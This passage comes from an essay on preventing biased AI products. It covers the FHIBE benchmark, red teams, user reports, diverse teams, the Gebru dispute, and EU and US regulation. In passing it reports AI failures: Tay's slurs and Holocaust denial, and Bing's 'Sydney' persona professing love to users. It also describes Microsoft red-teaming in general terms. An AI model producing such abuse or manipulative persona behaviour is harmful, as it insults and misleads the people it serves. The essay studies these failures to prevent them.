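Many older image collections consist of pictures that researchers took from the web without permission. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) presents an alternative, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, whose participants consented and were paid. They came from over 80 countries, and the benchmark contains 10,318 images of more than 1,900 people, according to Biometric Update's *Sony AI releases benchmark testing database for computer vision fairness testing*. The same article notes that Meta released a fairness test set called FACET in 2023. Sony's benchmark shows that a company can collect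 images of varied faces without the tactics that Google's contractors allegedly used in 2019.

The *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* forbids developers to train systems on the benchmark's pictures. This protects the test, because a network trained on those pictures will score too well on them. It also means that developers cannot use FHIBE to fill a shortage of training data that it reveals.

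Detailed information about each picture can help explain why a model is less accurate for some groups. Sony's researchers found that some models were less accurate for people who use the pronouns "she" and "her", and traced this to the greater variety of hairstyles among them. This agrees with the experiments on hair in face recognition. Developers would still have to show that acting on this finding reduces errors.

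FHIBE's datasheet does not list photo labelling as a task, but a team could still run a labelling app on the pictures, because "gorilla" is wrong for every one of them. If 2,000 of the pictures showed members of one group and the app mislabelled one in 1,000 of that group's photos, the team would have about a 14% chance of seeing no error. The true chance would be higher, because FHIBE has about five pictures per person and these are not independent.

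### Paid testers and red teams

Recruiting testers from an affected group is faster than changing the workforce because a company does not have to hire them as engineers. This remedy would have worked for Google Photos if enough Black testers had uploaded enough of their own pictures. For Tay, the testers' instructions mattered more than their backgrounds. No controlled study has yet compared the faults these testers find with those other testers find in the same AI product, so the case for recruiting them rests on arithmetic and individual examples.

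Microsoft now has a permanent team for the kind of hostile testing that Tay lacked. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI safety* (2025) reports that the company's AI red team has tested more than 100 generative AI products since 2018. The team looks for biased or inaccurate output as well as security holes. Its members act as attackers or ordinary users, try to provoke failures and pass what they find to the developers.

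Yonatan Zunger, who answered Alciné's complaint for Google in 2015, is one of the Microsoft staff who wrote *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that software can help testers cover more cases but that human judgement remains crucial. It calls for testers who know other languages and cultures, because what counts as offensive varies between them. This is a good argument for a varied red team, though the paper did not compare varied teams with uniform ones.

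Microsoft's launch of its Bing chatbot in February 2023 was a harder test of the company's new procedures. In conversations of 15 or more questions, the chatbot took on a persona called Sydney and told users that it loved them. CTech also mentions swearing and hate speech. In response, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions. Bird told CTech that the company had prepared for a long time, but that the technology "was not fully tested until it reached the users".

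Red-teaming may not be the reason Bing's failures were less severe than Tay's, because Bing also used a much more capable model and answered people privately instead of posting on Twitter. The number of products a red team has tested does not show how many faults it missed. To measure the benefit of red-teaming, a company could send randomly chosen new features to the red team, put the others through ordinary testing, and compare the faults found in each group after release.

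A red team that tried slurs in Tay's repetition game would have caught the chatbot's most obvious fault before release. It would have caught the fault in Google Photos only if someone had thought to test for the insulting label, or had run the app on many photos of Black people and read the labels.

### Reports from users

Alciné's tweet got a response within two hours, and users' reports also helped repair Bing. Bird's team reviewed examples people shared every day, looked for patterns and adjusted the chatbot's written instructions.

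A complaint is more useful when the company tests whether it reflects a wider problem. In September 2020 Twitter users posted examples in which the site's automatic cropping tool kept a white face and cut out a Black one. Twitter's researchers then found that the tool departed from equal treatment by 4% in favour of white people over Black people, and by 8% in favour of women over men. In 2021 the company stopped cropping most pictures automatically and paid outsiders to look for further biases in the tool.

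This is good evidence that reports can end a failure, but they work only after the harm has begun. They also work badly when users cannot see the fault. Anyone can recognise an insulting label on their own photo, but someone refused a loan by a system does not know how it treated other applicants.

### The case for diverse teams with authority

Natasha Crampton, who heads Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, argued in IT Pro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* that a diverse group of developers helps avoid training data that does not match the conditions in which people will use a product. The legal scholar Kimberly Houser told TechTarget that developers may overlook data from under-represented groups.

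Checklists and red teams can do some of this work, but somebody has to think of an insult or a danger before it can go on a checklist. People who have experienced a particular kind of abuse, or who use a product in an unusual way, are more likely to think of it first. The deaf colleague in the Brazilian and Portuguese interviews is one example. This is the strongest argument for diverse teams, and it holds even if their members don't write less biased code.

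Warnings have little effect if managers can ignore them. Cheng expected Tay to offend people, but Microsoft released it anyway. In 2017 the company created the Aether Committee, a group of engineers, salespeople and researchers, to advise on AI ethics. According to IT Pro, the committee could not make or enforce policy. Microsoft then set up the Office of Responsible AI, which writes company-wide rules and reviews sensitive projects.

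Such authority depends on senior managers. In March 2023, a month after Bing's troubled launch, the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which had helped product designers apply the company's principles. Microsoft kept its separate Office of Responsible AI.

In the best-known dispute over such warnings, Google's managers asked Gebru to either withdraw a paper she had co-written or remove the names of Google's employees from it. The paper was about the risks of large language models, including the racist and sexist language they can absorb from web text. Gebru replied with conditions and said she would arrange a date to leave if the company did not meet them.

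Google ended Gebru's employment immediately in December 2020. The company said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, wrote that the paper ignored relevant research on reducing the risks it described. More than 2,600 Google employees signed a letter protesting what they called research censorship. Two months later Google dismissed Mitchell, who had led its Ethical AI team with Gebru, saying she had broken its rules by moving confidential files.

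The public record does not show how much Google objected to the paper's quality, its message or Gebru's criticism of the company's diversity efforts. Later tests of dialect prejudice by Hofmann and colleagues showed that the paper's warning about web text was sound. Employees who watched the dispute had a reason to keep similar warnings to themselves, but one case cannot show whether Google would have built less biased models if Gebru had stayed.

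### The case against relying on hiring

In the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, programs written by women were no less biased than those written by men, so a company cannot assume that a new hire's background will make its product less biased. It also cannot include every affected group on every team. Sony's test pictures cover people from over 80 countries, many more than ten engineers could represent.

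Hiring is slow, and US employment law generally forbids companies to choose employees by race. A company could assemble a varied set of test pictures in months and use it for every product. Relying on hiring can also burden minority employees with the extra duty of checking for bias, unpaid and unrewarded, and give everyone else an excuse not to check.

These objections count against hiring diverse teams instead of testing, but they are weaker against a diverse team that also tests systematically. Other reasons to open jobs to more people have nothing to do with faulty software, so the lack of evidence about AI failures does not weaken them.

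### The retreat from diversity targets

American technology companies have reduced their diversity programmes since 2025. Meta ended its representation goals that January. In February Google told staff that it would stop setting hiring targets for under-represented groups, citing recent court decisions and President Trump's orders on federal contractors. It had previously aimed to raise the share of leaders from such groups by 30% between 2020 and 2025.

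Wired reported in November 2025 that Google, Meta and Microsoft had also stopped publishing annual workforce figures, so outsiders can no longer use new figures to estimate how many teams lack members of a particular group. If AI products now fail minorities more often or less often, it will be hard to tell whether the change in hiring contributed, because the models are changing much faster than the workforce.

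### Training data under the EU's AI Act

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets legal duties on data for developers of "high-risk" systems, mainly those that affect people's safety or rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, developers must know where their data came from, examine it for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures against the biases they find. They must pay particular attention to systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, as when a chatbot learns from its own conversations.

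The data must also be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Its statistical properties must suit the people the developer intends to use the system on, and it must take account of the place and setting of that intended use. Article 10 does not require equal numbers from each group. This is sensible because balanced datasets do not reliably produce equal accuracy, but it leaves developers to decide how many examples are enough.

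Article 13 adds a duty to report the system's performance for specific groups, but only "when appropriate", according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act has no equivalent rule about who builds a system, and mentions diverse development teams only as a possible subject for voluntary codes of conduct.

Nobody can yet show that Article 10 reduces failures, because its duties have not begun. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a July 2026 amendment moved the start date for the Act's listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI in some products already covered by other EU safety laws has until August 2028. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national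 authorities.

### Sensitive data for finding bias

The same amendment made it easier to look for bias. A developer cannot compare error rates by ethnicity without knowing people's ethnicity, but EU data protection law restricts the use of such information. The original Act made an exception for developers of high-risk systems. The new Article 4a extends it to developers of other AI systems and to organisations that use AI.

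The conditions remain strict. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 4a*, developers may use sensitive data only if they cannot correct the bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. They must restrict access to the sensitive data, not share it with other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The ban on sharing protects people's privacy but could make it harder for independent auditors to check the result.

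Article 4a permits looking for bias in systems outside the high-risk category but states that it creates no obligation to do so. IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* points out that a developer with data on ethnicity may still be unable to build a non-discriminatory system.

### Whether the EU rules would have covered the two cases

Google's "gorilla" label would probably have fallen outside Article 10. INNOQ's *Annex III* lists the eight high-risk areas, which include employment, education and policing but not photo albums. The biometrics category covers some systems that analyse people's bodies or faces, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude a supermarket camera that only recognises objects. By the same reasoning, an app that sorts pictures into "cars" and "gorillas" is not a biometric system, even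 when it mistakes a person for an animal.

Unlocking a phone with one's face is also outside the high-risk category, according to the European Commission's *Biometrics* page. Article 10 would therefore not have required a representative set of faces for the unlocking feature that Google collected face scans for in 2019.

Article 10 would not have covered Tay either, since entertaining people on Twitter is not a high-risk use. The Act requires a chatbot's developer to make clear that people are talking to a machine, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the 2026 amendment did not postpone this duty. But Tay's users already knew it was a chatbot. The Act's adversarial testing requirement is more relevant, but it covers only the most powerful general-purpose models, which would not have included Tay.

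Another part of the 2026 amendment shows how a law could cover this kind of failure. It bans the release of systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent if such images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the developer lacks adequate safeguards. The Act has no similar rule for racist abuse, but one would have closely fitted the repetition game, because anyone could reproduce the fault.

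### Anti-discrimination rules in the United States

No federal law deals specifically with discrimination by AI, but older civil rights laws still apply to employers, landlords and lenders when they use it. In April 2025, however, the president ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases in which a practice has unequal effects without discriminatory intent, which is the kind of harm that skewed training data usually causes.

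Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The original would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new law, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, drops that duty. The new law instead requires documentation and notices, and gives people rights when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them, such as one on a job or a loan.

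The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI, the developer of Grok, delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It voids contract clauses that make another party cover a company's liability for the company's own discriminatory acts (Holland & Knight, 2026). Neither this law nor the one it replaced would have covered Google Photos or Tay, because those products did not make important decisions about people.

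Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an annual independent audit comparing selection rates by sex and race. When researchers checked 391 employers in early 2024, they found only 18 published audits. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under the law, so the researchers could not tell who was breaking it and who was exempt. The law would not have applied to Google Photos or Tay, but its results show that a testing requirement achieves little when companies can decide whether it applies to them.

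The federal order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Its example of what to avoid is an AI model that changed the race of historical figures, as Gemini had done. The order covers government purchases, so it would not have stopped Google or Microsoft from releasing a consumer app. If an agency had wanted to buy Tay, the chatbot's Holocaust denial would have failed the requirement of historical accuracy. The order does not require vendors to measure error gaps. A developer who wants government contracts may also hesitate to correct a skewed model if the correction could look ideological.
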